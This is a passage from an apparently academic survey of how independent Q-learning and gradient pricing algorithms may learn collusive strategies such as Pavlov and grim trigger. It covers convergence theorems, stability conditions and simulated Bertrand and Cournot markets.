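Suppose B uses Pavlov and both sellers went high last week. If A keeps going high, it earns $R$ every week. If A undercuts, it earns $T$ this week, $P$ next week and $R$ from then on. The two paths are identical from the third week on, and only the first two weeks matter:

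$$R+\delta R>T+\delta P \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \delta>\frac{T-R}{R-P}.$$

In the running game the threshold is $(5-4)/(4-1)=1/3$. Usui and Ueda also require $T+P<2R$, which holds because 6 is less than 8. This is equivalent to the threshold being below 1, which it must be for any discount factor to meet it.

At $\delta=0.9$, the values in each state are as follows.

| State | B's next price | A goes high | A goes low |
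|---|---|---|---|
| HH or LL | High | 40 | $5+0.9+32.4=38.3$ |
| HL or LH | Low | $0+0.9+32.4=33.3$ | $1+36=37$ |

Going high is better in the first row and going low is better in the second, which matches the Pavlov strategy. The second row also shows that the punishment ends only once A goes low too. If A refuses during the punishment week, the prices differ again and B goes low for another week, much as in Abreu's punishment scheme. A has no reason to refuse, because going low is also the more profitable choice that week.

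Grim trigger's threshold is lower because its punishment never ends. At a discount factor of 0.3, grim trigger deters undercutting but Pavlov does not. Always going low against a Pavlov rival earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, which is worth 5.82, while going high every week is worth 5.71.

With some other payoffs, Pavlov cannot sustain cooperation however patient the players are. If the reward for undercutting is 7.5 instead of 5, always charging the low price against Pavlov earns an average of 4.25 a week, more than the 4 from cooperating. Grim trigger still sustains cooperation in that game at discount factors above about 0.54.

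### Why tit-for-tat fails

Because forgiving a tit-for-tat rival's slip pays better than retaliating (40 against 26.3 at $\delta=0.9$), a learner facing such a rival would stop retaliating.

The shortcut shows that more patience or different payoffs would not generally make tit-for-tat optimal. A tit-for-tat rival looks only at A's last price. If A went high last week, the rival will go high this week, whether or not it undercut A last week. A therefore faces the same choice after HH as after HL, but tit-for-tat prescribes a high price after HH and a low price after HL. Both can be optimal only if A is exactly indifferent between them. According to Usui and Ueda, that requires $T+S=R+P$ and a discount factor of exactly $(T-R)/(R-S)$. Both sums are 5 in the running game, so A is indifferent at $\delta=0.25$, and tit-for-tat fails at every other discount factor.

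Above that value, the best reply to tit-for-tat is to always cooperate. But the best reply to a seller that always cooperates is to always defect, and the best reply to that is also to always defect. So if two patient sellers take turns learning and one starts with tit-for-tat, they end up at the static Nash equilibrium.

### Learning against grim trigger

A strategy can be a fixed point in theory and still be hard to learn about. Usui and Ueda ran Q-learning against rivals with fixed strategies in a game where undercutting earns 6 instead of 5, which puts the thresholds for $\delta$ at 0.4 for grim trigger and 2/3 for Pavlov. Against Pavlov, the learner learned Pavlov at $\delta=0.9$ and always defect at $\delta=0.2$, as predicted.

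Against grim trigger at $\delta=0.2$, the learner should also have learned always defect, because undercutting is worth 6.25 and pricing high at most 5.25. Instead it learned grim trigger. The rival never returns to the high price after a defection, so the learner can try undercutting a high-price rival only once per game. With a learning rate of 0.2 and starting values of 0, that one try raises the Q-value for undercutting to just 1.2, while the Q-value for the high price rises with every week of cooperation.

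This learner cooperated because it had almost no data on the alternative, though an observer would probably conclude that the threat had deterred it. The threat was too weak to deter anyone who knew the payoffs. When Usui and Ueda made the rival choose the wrong price 1 percent of the time, the two sellers could return to high prices and the learner could try undercutting repeatedly. It then learned to always defect at $\delta=0.2$ and to play grim trigger at $\delta=0.9$, as the theory predicts.

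### From always defect to Pavlov

The fixed-point test shows where learners could stop, but not whether they would get there. Bertrand and colleagues prove that learners can reach Pavlov even if they start by always defecting. The proof covers self-play, in which both sellers use the same Q-table.

They first consider learners that never explore. Everything then depends on the starting values. Take the running game with $\delta=0.9$, a learning rate of 0.1 and these starting values:

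- After LL, 25 for the low price and 20 for the high price.
- After HH, 35 for the low price and 30 for the high price.
- After HL or LH, any values that favour the low price.

The low price has the higher value in every state, so the sellers start with the strategy "always defect". Both charged the low price in the week before the first.

| Weeks | Prices | Q-value that drives the change | Strategy |
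|---|---|---|---|
| 1–41 | Both low | Low price after LL falls from 25 to 19.9 | Always defect |
| 42–51 | Both high, then both low, in turn | Low price after HH falls from 35 to 29.9 | Lose-shift |
| 52 onwards | Both high | High price after HH rises from 30 towards 40 | Pavlov |

In the first phase the sellers earn 1 a week, and the value they assign to the low price after LL falls towards its true level of 10. Once it drops below 20, the high price looks better, so both sellers switch to it in the same week and earn 4 each. But they still favour the low price after HH, so they return to it the next week. This alternation gradually lowers the value they assign to the low price after HH. Once that value falls below 30, they keep choosing the high price.

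The starting values have to be optimistic, but within limits. In this game, the theorem requires the value of the high price after LL to start between 10 and about 24.2. Below 10, the sellers would never leave the price war, because even a long run of low profits would not make the high price look better. The value of the high price after HH has to start between 24.2 and 40, and above the starting value of the low price after LL. During the alternation, the value of the low price after HH approaches 24.2, so if the value of the high price after HH starts below that level, the sellers may alternate forever.

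Engineers can set the starting values of a Q-table directly, but not those of a neural network. Bertrand and colleagues therefore suggest a warm-up period with completely random prices, which teaches the learner to always defect. In the running game, a full warm-up gives starting values of 30 for the low price and 29 for the high price in every state. These values fall outside the theorem's range, but the same updates still lead to Pavlov in 16 weeks, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary in this game.

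Bertrand and colleagues then add exploration. Their $\varepsilon$ is the probability of charging the price with the lower Q-value, which is half of the $\varepsilon$ used so far, so prices would be completely random at one half. They require $\varepsilon$ to be below one half and small enough for Pavlov to remain a best reply to itself. In the running game at $\delta=0.9$, this means that each seller charges the wrong price in fewer than one week in six. With a small learning rate, no single experiment moves a Q-value far, and with a small $\varepsilon$ experiments are rare, so the learners probably follow nearly the same path as before. The number of weeks they need is inversely proportional to the learning rate.

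The theorem with exploration is slightly weaker than its summary suggests. In its formal statement, the learners reach "Pavlov or lose-shift", and two lose-shift sellers spend half their time in a price war. In the accompanying simulations, Bertrand and colleagues ran 100 pairs for 2,000 rounds at each combination of learning rate and $\varepsilon$. Cooperation was common when both parameters were small, and no pair cooperated at $\varepsilon=0.2$.

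One sentence in their paper lists the fixed points as always defect, lose-shift and Pavlov, which seems to conflict with Usui and Ueda. This looks like a slip, because the paper's table marks grim trigger as a fixed point and lose-shift as not one, and the calculation above confirms the table. Lose-shift matters only as a stage on the learning path. Grim trigger does not appear on that path, because to adopt it the sellers would first have to revise what they do after HH, and two sellers who always defect never reach that state.

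### What self-play contributes

Two sellers who share a Q-table and never explore always charge the same price, so they never experience HL or LH. Pavlov punishes undercutting by charging the low price in those states, but that low price is left over from the initial always-defect strategy. The sellers learn to return to high prices after a price war and to keep them high, but they don't learn to retaliate. The proof with exploration is similar, because experiments are so rare that the values after HL and LH hardly change. The resulting strategy still deters undercutting, since 40 is more than 38.3, but deterrence played no part in how the sellers arrived at it.

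In the deep-learning experiment in the same paper, retaliation did emerge during training, though still in self-play. Bertrand and colleagues trained a small neural network against a random opponent for 500 iterations and then against itself, while $\varepsilon$ fell from one half to 0.01. The network began to cooperate after HL (being undercut), and then after LL and HH. Around iteration 6,000 it began to defect after HL, which completed the Pavlov strategy.

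Sharing a table also solves a coordination problem. In the example, both sellers leave the price war in week 42, and each earns 4. Suppose instead that they have separate tables and A switches a week early. A earns 0 that week, while B earns 5 by charging the low price. If A's best Q-value after HL is 15, the update lowers its Q-value for the high price after LL from 20 to 19.35. This is below the 19.93 for the low price, so A goes back to the low price.

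Bertrand and colleagues call self-play the major limitation of their analysis. They point to simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn in which separate learners still cooperated most of the time. Those learners moved between several strategies but mostly played Pavlov. Proving a similar result would require working out how much time a pair of learners spends on each strategy in the long run, which Bertrand and colleagues leave for later work.

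### Which strategy separate learners reach

One way to study selection without self-play is to move repeatedly from a strategy to its best reply. Meylahn (2021), in *Limiting dynamics for Q-learning with memory one in two-player, two-action games*, maps these moves as a graph. In the prisoner's dilemma, the graph has exactly three absorbing states, where the process stops, which agrees with Usui and Ueda's count. At some discount factors, the process can also cycle.

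The running game is small enough to trace by hand. Let $\delta=0.9$, and let the sellers take turns, each learning the exact best reply to the other's current strategy. Thirteen of the sixteen possible starting strategies lead to always defect. Pavlov and its opposite, which specifies the other price in every state, both lead to Pavlov. Only grim trigger leads to grim trigger. If both sellers change at the same time, they can cycle. A seller using grim trigger and one using Pavlov would swap strategies forever, since each strategy is the best reply to itself.

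This evidence suggests that patient learners would defect most of the time, but it may not apply to ordinary Q-learners, which learn while their rivals' strategies are still changing and adjust their own in small steps. In *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schaefer (2023) simulated pairs of Q-learners with separate Q-tables that learned at the same time. The simulations covered 150,000 combinations of payoffs, discount factors, learning rates and exploration probabilities, with 100 games of a million rounds for each.

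Schaefer looked for a rule that would predict when cooperative strategies appear, starting from a choice between grim trigger and always defect. Suppose that a seller expects its rival to use grim trigger with probability $p$ and always defect otherwise. In the running game at $\delta=0.9$, the payoffs are:

| | Rival uses grim trigger | Rival always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Use grim trigger** | 40 | 9 |
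| **Always defect** | 14 | 10 |

Grim trigger is the better choice if $p$ is above $1/27$, or about 4 percent. The range of $p$ above this threshold is the basin of attraction of cooperation, and the range below it is that of defection. In evolutionary models, a population that starts in either basin moves towards the corresponding strategy.

The size of the basins was an imperfect guide, so Schaefer also measured how strongly each one attracts the population. He pictures the population as a ball on a landscape with a hilltop at the break-even point, and compares how far the ball would fall on each side. Cooperative strategies begin to appear when the ratio of the fall towards cooperation to the fall towards defection reaches roughly $\delta/(1-\delta)$ times a correction for the learning rate and exploration. At $\delta=0.9$ this threshold is 9 before the correction, which usually raises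 it. The ratio in the running game is about 9,300, so the rule predicts cooperation.

The sucker's payoff $S$ does not appear in the thresholds for grim trigger or Pavlov, but it strongly affects which strategy learners settle on. Suppose that a seller whose rival undercuts it loses 20 instead of earning 0. Grim trigger and Pavlov are still fixed points at $\delta=0.9$, and cooperation still has the larger basin, with 55 percent of the range. But the ratio of the two falls decreases to about 1.8, so Schaefer's rule predicts defection for nearly all the learners he considered. A learner has to set the high price alone now and then before a pair can cooperate, and here it loses 20 each time.

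Schaefer's rule is a pattern fitted to simulations, not a theorem, and he estimated the correction from the same data. It also leaves out grim trigger as an outcome, because he counted a pair as cooperative only if it would recover from a price war and neither seller would be undercut more than half the time. When he included unforgiving strategies, he found no comparably clear pattern.

Starting values mattered less in these simulations than in Bertrand and colleagues' proof. Schaefer started his learners at the value of permanent cooperation, which is 40 in the running game. When he started them at the value of permanent defection instead, they cooperated less often, but the boundary between cooperation and defection stayed in about the same place.

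Patience and slow forgetting seem to favour Pavlov. *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that two Q-learners with strong memories and long-sighted expectations both came to act like Pavlov. Other pairs grew tolerant of defection, and their cooperation eventually broke down. Dolgopolov's formula can't predict whether learners will adopt grim trigger or Pavlov, because he derived it for algorithms such as stateless Q-learning, which cannot represent either strategy.

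Most of the cooperative pairs in Schaefer's simulations were of three kinds. Some played Pavlov, which appeared as soon as conditions began to favour cooperation. Some alternated between joint high and joint low prices, as two lose-shift sellers do. The third kind always cooperated, and these pairs tended to replace the Pavlov pairs where the payoffs and discount factor favoured cooperation most strongly. A pair that always cooperates is not at a fixed point. At $\delta=0.9$, either seller could raise its total from 40 to 50 by charging the low price every week, since the other would never respond.

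## Which equilibria attract learners in general repeated games

The prisoner's dilemma with one-period memory is small enough to check strategy by strategy. For larger games, a learning rule that reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game would help. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proved that no rule in a broad class of simple rules does this. In this class, called uncoupled dynamics, a player's adjustment may depend on everyone's current strategy and on its own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Independent learners meet this condition because they do not know what their rivals earn.

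One of the two proofs uses a game with three players in a circle. Each player chooses one of two options and earns 1 if its choice differs from the next player's. The players cannot all succeed at once, and in the only equilibrium each player chooses each option with probability 1/2.

If player 3's payoff for one of its two kinds of mismatch rises from 1 to 1.1, player 1 chooses one option 52.4 percent of the time in the new equilibrium, while the others still mix evenly. A rule that always converges must keep player 1's mix unchanged at that equilibrium. But player 1's rule cannot use player 3's payoffs, so it must also keep player 1's mix unchanged at 52.4 percent in the original game when the others mix evenly. The same argument applies to every mix close to one half, so if player 1 alone drifts away from one half, its rule does not move it back. By symmetry, the same is true of the other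 players.

The equilibrium is unstable. Near an equilibrium, the eigenvalues of the dynamics give the rates at which small disturbances grow or shrink, and stability requires all of them to have negative real parts. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the players' own tendencies to return, which is zero here, so their real parts cannot all be negative.

The result applies to smooth, deterministic rules that use only the current strategies. Uncoupled rules do converge in some families of games, including two-player zero-sum games and games that players can solve by eliminating dominated strategies, such as the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Hart and Mas-Colell's follow-up, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, showed that players who experiment at random and recall the last two periods can find a pure equilibrium of the one-shot game whenever one exists.

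Ordinary Q-learning has no such guarantee. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites an experiment on a grid game with a unique set of equilibrium Q-values, in which independent Q-learners converged in 20 percent of trials. Nash-Q, an algorithm that also tracks the other players' payoffs, converged in every trial. Theorems about independent learners therefore need to restrict either the game or where the learners start.

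### A folk theorem for learners

Askenazi-Golan and colleagues study Q-learners that start near an equilibrium that is strict, subgame perfect and based on a finite number of past periods. They prove that if the learners' initial Q-values are close enough to those of the equilibrium, and the learners explore and learn slowly enough, they keep its strategy forever with a probability as close to 1 as desired.

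"Close enough" depends on the smallest gap, in any state, between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions. The proof lets the starting values differ from the equilibrium values by up to a quarter of that gap. Here are the figures for the running game at $\delta=0.9$:

| Strategy of both sellers | Smallest gap | Allowed starting error |
|---|---|---|
| Pavlov | 1.7 | 0.425 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0.25 |
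| Always defect | 1 | 0.25 |

Pavlov's smallest gap is 1.7, where staying high is worth 40 and undercutting is worth 38.3. Grim trigger's gap is 26 after a week of high prices, but only 1 once the price war has begun, when going low is worth 10 and going high is worth 9.

Within this neighbourhood, only a rival's experiments can push a Q-value far from its equilibrium level. One experiment has little effect if there are many ordinary weeks in the same state before and after it, but two in close succession might change the strategy. The proof therefore makes experiments very rare. In week $t$, each player experiments with probability $\gamma/t$, where $\gamma$ is a small constant that also scales the learning rate.

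For Pavlov in the running game, the proof requires a $\gamma$ of about 0.00001 for a 95 percent guarantee. At that value, the probability that either seller experiments at all in a million weeks is about 1 in 3,500. Even a Q-value updated every week would move only about 0.014 percent of the way to its target in that time. The sellers keep their strategy largely because they hardly explore or learn. The bounds are probably loose, and faster learners may well stay near the equilibrium too, but this proof does not cover them.

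*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) proves a related result for epsilon-greedy Q-learning with a positive $\varepsilon$. Strict solutions are asymptotically stable, so learners who start near one move towards it. The neighbourhood's radius is half the smallest gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions, which is as far as all the Q-values can move without changing which action has the highest value.

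Askenazi-Golan and colleagues combine their theorem with a version of the folk theorem for players with finite recall. If the players are patient enough, strict equilibria with finite recall come as close as desired to almost any payoffs that the folk theorem allows, so Q-learners can learn these equilibria. In the running game, they include the lopsided arrangement in which A averages 4.7 and B only 1.2.

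Such an equilibrium may require long recall. To make it strict, Askenazi-Golan and colleagues extend its punishment phase by one period, which with two players can add as many as seven periods of recall. If each player has two prices to choose from, the added recall alone could multiply the number of states by 16,384.

### Gradient learners and restarted games

Many modern learning algorithms directly adjust the probabilities of their actions or strategies instead of keeping a table of values. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove a parallel theorem for a family of such methods. A gradient learner shifts probability towards strategies with above-average payoffs. Under replicator dynamics, the shift is also proportional to the strategy's current probability, so a rarely used strategy gains probability slowly even when its payoff is high. Learners of either type that start near a strict equilibrium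 with finite recall converge to its play with high probability if their steps are small enough.

However, they may not learn the equilibrium's full strategy. If both sellers always set the high price, their responses to a price cut never affect what they earn, so the gradient does not correct small errors in those responses. The theorem therefore treats two strategies as equivalent if they differ only after histories that never occur.

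The two theorems also assume different ways of playing. Q-learning is usually continuing, meaning that the sellers play one endless game and update as they go. Gradient learning is usually episodic, meaning that the sellers restart the repeated game many times. The discount factor is then the probability that an episode continues for another week. At $\delta=0.9$, an episode lasts ten weeks on average.

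This difference affects how much learners earn after they converge. Suppose two Q-learners have both learned grim trigger but still explore with $\varepsilon=0.1$. If either one tries the low price, a price war starts, and with one-period memory it ends only when both happen to try the high price in the same week. They would both charge the high price in only about 2.5 percent of weeks, even though their Q-tables prescribe cooperation. Episodic learners would return to the high price at the start of each new episode.

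Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that the Q-learners' discounted payoffs are close to those of the equilibrium, but these payoffs are discounted from the first week of learning. At $\delta=0.9$, payoffs after week 100 carry less than 0.003 percent of the total weight, so the result could still hold if the sellers fell into a long price war after that.

### The size of the basins

Two sellers who always defect are also at a strict equilibrium with finite recall. So the theorem showing that cooperation can be learned also applies to the static Nash equilibrium, whenever that equilibrium is strict. The cooperative and static equilibria each have their own basin of attraction. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues say in their conclusion that standard algorithms tend to find the basins around strict equilibria, but their theorems assume that the learners start inside one. They leave open how large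 the basins are, and therefore where an untrained learner would end up.

*Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) answers part of this question for a simplified prisoner's dilemma. Its sellers remember only whether both set the high price last week. This leaves four strategies, of which grim trigger and always defect can be equilibria. Each seller keeps its strategy fixed for a batch of weeks while it estimates Q-values against its rival's current strategy. It then moves the values that guide its prices a fraction of the way towards the new estimates. This fraction is the policy learning rate.

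If the fraction is 1, sellers switch fully to their best replies. In the running game at $\delta=0.9$, the best reply to grim trigger is grim trigger, and the best reply to each of the other three strategies is to always defect. When the sellers start at random and sometimes skip an update, they end up at grim trigger with probability 1/4.

When learners update in small steps, the equilibrium they reach can depend on which of them changes strategy first. Suppose A starts with grim trigger and B always defects. After a week of high prices, A values the high price 10 more than the low price, and B values it 10 less. Given the other's current strategy, A's target is to value the high price 1 less than the low price, and B's is to value it 26 more. If each closes 1 percent of the remaining distance to its target in every update, B switches to the high price after 33 updates and so adopts grim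 trigger, while A would need 239 updates to abandon it.

A can also give up first, as happens at $\delta=0.26$, where grim trigger barely deters undercutting and B's target is therefore only about 0.05 above zero. Martucci and colleagues found that slower updating favors whichever equilibrium has the larger differences between Q-values. As the policy learning rate approaches zero, the probability of reaching grim trigger lies between 1/16 and 3/4. The lower bound is the probability that both sellers start with that strategy.

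For all the equilibria described so far, where learners end up depends on where they start. Wang and Wu remove this dependence by having players occasionally abandon even a successful strategy. Their players hold beliefs about each other's strategies, respond to those beliefs almost optimally, and test them against observed play. They replace any belief that fails. They also sometimes replace a belief that passes, but less often when they expect to earn more.

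Suppose the probability that a player replaces a belief that has passed its test is $0.1^{V/10}$, where $V$ is the player's discounted payoff. In the running game, this probability is 10 percent for a seller in a permanent price war ($V=10$) and 0.01 percent for a seller in permanent cooperation ($V=40$). The price war would therefore not last. Neither would an arrangement worth 47 to A and 12 to B, because B would replace its belief about 6 percent of the time. As these replacements and testing errors become rarer, the players spend almost all their time near equilibria that give the worst-off player as much as possible.

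Wang and Wu apply this to Cournot competition and prove that every outcome that persists in the long run is collusive, given enough patience, recall and monitoring accuracy, and suitable learning settings. If the firms are symmetric, profits can come arbitrarily close to the monopoly level. But these firms know their own payoff functions and model their rivals, so they are not independent learners. Finding the selected equilibrium could also take a very long time. If two sellers with one-period memory hold beliefs in steps of ten percentage points, they have about 214 million combinations of beliefs to search at random.

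### Stability as a differential equation

In *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, Possnig (2024) asks which equilibria learners can reach when they choose from a continuous range of actions. Each learner has a critic, which estimates the value of each action in each state, and an actor, which moves the policy a small step towards the action with the highest estimated value. Random noise in the policy provides exploration.

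If the critic's estimates become accurate quickly enough and the actor's steps shrink at a suitable rate, the noise averages out. The policies $\rho$ of all the learners then follow the differential equation

$$\frac{d\rho}{dt}=B(\rho)-\rho,$$

where $B(\rho)$ contains each learner's best response to the others' current policies. The policies come to rest where everyone is already playing a best response, which means at an equilibrium. Possnig proves that the learners converge to a stable equilibrium with positive probability and to an unstable one with probability zero. The positive probability may be small, and Possnig does not rule out that learners end up in a cycle instead.

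A Cournot duopoly shows how the test works. Suppose the price is 13 minus total output and each unit costs 1 to produce. If the rival produces $x_2$, a seller's best response is $6-x_2/2$, which has slope $-1/2$. In the static Nash equilibrium, both sellers produce 4 and each earns 16. Their joint profit would be highest if both produced 3, and each would then earn 18.

Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be small departures from the Nash output. Without any memory, they change according to

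$$\frac{d}{dt}\begin{pmatrix}d_1\\ d_2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-\tfrac12\\ -\tfrac12&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}d_1\\ d_2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are $-3/2$ and $-1/2$. If both sellers overproduce by the same amount, their errors shrink at rate 3/2. If one overproduces and the other underproduces by the same amount, the errors shrink at rate 1/2, because each seller's error partly justifies the other's. Both eigenvalues are negative, so static Nash is stable.

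### How the observed state changes the outcome

Now suppose the price varies randomly around its expected level, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 0.5. Both sellers see the price but not each other's output. They also track a common state, A or B, and learn a separate output for each state. Possnig compares two rules for updating the state. The table uses a price of 5, the expected price in the static Nash equilibrium, as the cutoff between high and low.

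| Current state | Price | Next state, last-price rule | Next state, switching rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Above 5 | B | A |
| A | 5 or below | A | B |
| B | Above 5 | B | B |
| B | 5 or below | A | A |

The last-price rule sets the state based only on whether the last price was high or low. The switching rule changes the state after a low price and keeps it the same after a high price. The two rules differ only in state A.

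Suppose both sellers start at the Nash output in both states, and seller 2 drifts toward producing slightly less in A and slightly more in B. State A is now more profitable for seller 1. Under the switching rule, seller 1 can stay in A by producing less, which keeps the price high, and can leave B by producing more, which pushes the price down. Its best response is therefore to move in the same directions as seller 2, but further, by about 0.024 in each state if seller 2 moved by 0.01. Seller 2 then has a reason to move further still, and the pair leaves the Nash equilibrium.

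Possnig's condition expresses this as a single number. Static Nash is stable if

$$\left|\,b+\zeta\,\frac{u_2}{u_{11}}\right|<1,$$

and unstable if the left side is above 1. Here $b$ is the slope of the one-shot best response, $u_2$ is the effect of the rival's output on a seller's profit, and $u_{11}$ is the curvature of that profit in the seller's own output. The term $\zeta$ measures how strongly output affects the chances of changing state, adding up the effects in both states and adjusting for discounting.

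In the example, $b=-1/2$ and $u_2/u_{11}=(-4)/(-2)=2$. Under the last-price rule, extra output makes a move from B to A more likely and a move from A to B less likely by the same amount. These effects cancel, so $\zeta$ is zero, the left side is 1/2, and static Nash remains stable. Under the switching rule, extra output makes both moves more likely. At $\delta=0.9$, $\zeta$ is about 1.44 and the left side is about 2.37, so the learners cannot settle on static Nash.

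The sellers can settle on a system of rewards and punishments instead. In this example, each seller produces about 3.72 in state A and 4.28 in state B. They spend about 87 percent of their time in A and earn an average of 16.69, or 0.34 on the collusion index measured in profits. Linearising the differential equation around this equilibrium gives only negative eigenvalues, the closest to zero being about $-0.25$. The equilibrium is therefore stable, and by Possnig's theorem the sellers reach it with positive probability.

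The punishment deters cheating. A seller in A could raise its output to 4.14 and earn 0.18 more that week, but this would raise the probability of moving to B from 13 to 39 percent, at an expected cost of about 0.53. In B, the sellers have to push the price down before they can return to A, much as under Pavlov.

If noise gave the price a standard deviation above about 0.96, changes in output would affect the state too weakly to destabilise the static Nash equilibrium, even under the switching rule.

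Possnig proves the general version for a family of Cournot markets with sufficiently patient sellers. In these markets, some switching state makes static Nash unstable and supports a symmetric equilibrium with low output in one state and high output in the other. Whether the learners can reach that equilibrium depends on its stability. Under the last-price rule with a common cutoff, static Nash is the only symmetric equilibrium in the same markets.

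This is compatible with the theorem of Askenazi-Golan and colleagues, which makes a strict static Nash equilibrium learnable whatever the sellers remember. The theorem guarantees stability only in a neighbourhood whose size depends on the number of available actions. If sellers can choose only whole units of output, a seller loses 1 by moving from 4 to 3 or 5, and a tiny change in the rival's policy does not alter the seller's best response. If they can choose in steps of 0.1, a seller loses only 0.01 by moving one step, and in steps of 0.01 it loses 0.0001. The neighbourhood shrinks in proportion, and disappears when output is continuous.

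### Price competition and limits on data

The stability condition also applies outside Cournot markets. Suppose two sellers set prices, production is free, and each sells 12 units minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. The static Nash price is 4, and the price that maximizes joint profit is 6. The one-shot best response has slope 1/4, so static Nash is stable when the sellers have no memory. If a switching state responds to the sum of the two prices, measured with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.5, the expression inside the bars is about 1.69, so static Nash is again unlearnable.

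*Monitoring, Market Primitives, and the Stability of Algorithmic Collusion* (Possnig, 2026) develops the analysis for Bertrand competition. It derives necessary and sufficient conditions for learners to reach Nash equilibria, and these depend jointly on the state variables the algorithms observe and on market conditions. The paper then uses them to evaluate two policies: limiting the data pricing algorithms can use, and requiring competition among software suppliers.

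The Cournot example suggests that a limit on data would have to cover what the software stores as well as what it receives. Both rules in the table use the same input, last week's price, and both store a single bit. A regulator that let software use only the last price would permit both rules, although static Nash is stable under the first and unlearnable under the second. To tell them apart, the regulator would have to examine how the software updates its state.

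A different reason competition among software suppliers could matter is that sellers with different programs might disagree about whether a punishment had begun. The 2024 model assumes that all the sellers track the same state, so that they reward and punish at the same time. Sellers that buy the same program and feed it the same public prices would track the same state automatically.

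## Q-learning in simulated price competition

The convergence theorems do not establish where untrained learners end up, and economists have mostly studied this with simulations. In an early simulation, Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak (2008) had Q-learners choose quantities in a Cournot market. The learners produced less than the static Nash quantity, which kept the price high, and Waltman and Kaymak called this collusion. Calvano and colleagues doubt that label because output fell even further when the learners were myopic and had no memory. Such learners cannot sustain collusion through punishment, so they had probably failed to find their best strategy. Calvano and colleagues therefore examined their own learners' strategies as well as the prices.

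### The simulated market

Two sellers offer competing products, and buyers can also choose to buy nothing. Seller 1 sells

$$q_1=\frac{e^{(a_1-p_1)/\mu}}{e^{(a_1-p_1)/\mu}+e^{(a_2-p_2)/\mu}+e^{a_0/\mu}}.$$

This formula is called logit demand. $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the quality of the two products, and $a_0$ is the appeal of buying nothing. The parameter $\mu$ measures how different the products are. As it approaches zero, buyers care only about which product offers the most quality for its price.

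In the baseline market, both products have a quality of 2 and cost 1 to produce, $a_0$ is 0, $\mu$ is 1/4 and the discount factor is 0.95. The formula then gives the following profits per period:

| Prices (A, B) | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.47, 1.47 (static Nash) | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| 1.78, 1.78 | 0.322 | 0.322 |
| 1.62, 1.78 | 0.354 | 0.238 |
| 1.92, 1.92 (joint-profit maximum) | 0.337 | 0.337 |

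If both sellers charge 1.78, A can raise its profit for one period by about 10 percent by cutting its price to 1.62. B's profit falls by about a quarter.

The sellers choose simultaneously from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43, slightly below the Nash price, and 1.97, slightly above the monopoly price. Each seller's state is the pair of prices from the previous period. This gives $15\times15=225$ states and, with 15 possible prices in each, 3,375 Q-values per seller.

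### A run from start to finish

Each Q-value starts at the discounted profit that the price would earn against a rival choosing prices at random forever. Exploration is epsilon-greedy, and its probability in period $t$ is

$$\varepsilon_t=e^{-\beta t}.$$

Calvano and colleagues analyse in most detail the setting with a learning rate of 0.15 and $\beta=0.000004$. Prices are completely random at first, and $\varepsilon$ falls to 37 percent after 250,000 periods, 14 percent after 500,000 and 1.8 percent after a million. Random exploration alone updates each Q-value about 20 times on average, which reduces the weight of its starting value to less than 4 percent.

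Profits are fairly high at the start, but only because the average random price is above the Nash price. To separate this effect from learning, Calvano and colleagues calculated what the sellers would earn if they charged roughly the Nash price whenever they were not exploring. Actual profits soon rose above this level, and the gap widened as exploration declined.

A run ends when neither seller's preferred price has changed in any of the 225 states for 100,000 periods in a row. Calvano and colleagues set a limit of a billion periods, but nearly all runs settled before then. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times.

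The sellers often settled on different patterns although they started out identical. In 28 percent of runs, they charged the same constant price. In 37 percent, each charged a constant price but the two prices differed. The rest ended in cycles, mostly of two periods.

### What raises and lowers profits

Calvano and colleagues found high profits across 10,000 combinations of learning rates between 0.025 and 0.25 and values of $\beta$ up to 0.00002. The average profit index ranged from about 0.70 to 0.90. It was highest when the sellers learned slowly and explored for a long time, but fell when they learned too slowly or explored for too long.

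Changes to the market mattered more:

| Change from the baseline | Average profit index |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One seller's cost is 0.5 instead of 1 | 0.76 |
| One seller's cost is 0.25 instead of 1 | 0.71 |
| 100 prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | Below 0.60 |
| Discount factor of 0.35 | 0.16 |

In theory, adding sellers makes collusion harder. In these simulations it also makes learning harder, because each Q-table has 3,375 entries with two sellers, about 50,000 with three and 759,375 with four, so the same amount of exploration updates each entry far less often. When Calvano and colleagues let three sellers explore for longer and learn more slowly, the index rose from 0.64 to about 0.75. Some of the drop in the table therefore reflects incomplete learning. Punishments with three or four sellers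 tended to be harsher and last longer.

The simulated sellers coordinated even when their costs differed, although economists usually expect unequal costs to hinder collusion because firms must agree on how to split the gains as well as on the price level. The outcome favoured the high-cost seller. When one seller's cost was 0.25 and the other's was 1, the ratio of profit to Nash profit was 44 percent higher for the high-cost seller than for the low-cost seller. Maximising joint profit would require the low-cost seller to make more of the sales. The high-cost seller might then earn less than in the static Nash equilibrium, and the simulation did not allow side payments to compensate it.

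The effect of patience broadly matches the theory, in which grim trigger can sustain the monopoly price only at discount factors above about 0.40. The index fell steadily as the discount factor decreased, and at 0.35 it was barely above the 0.12 that sellers would score just by rounding the Nash price up to the next available price. But below 0.35 the index rose slightly. Calvano and colleagues think this is because the discount factor also affects how fast the sellers learn. With a learning rate of 0.15, a new profit figure has a weight of about 0.75 percent in a settled Q-value at $\delta=0.95$, but almost 10 percent at $\delta=0.35$. An impatient seller's estimates therefore swing more with its rival's random prices.

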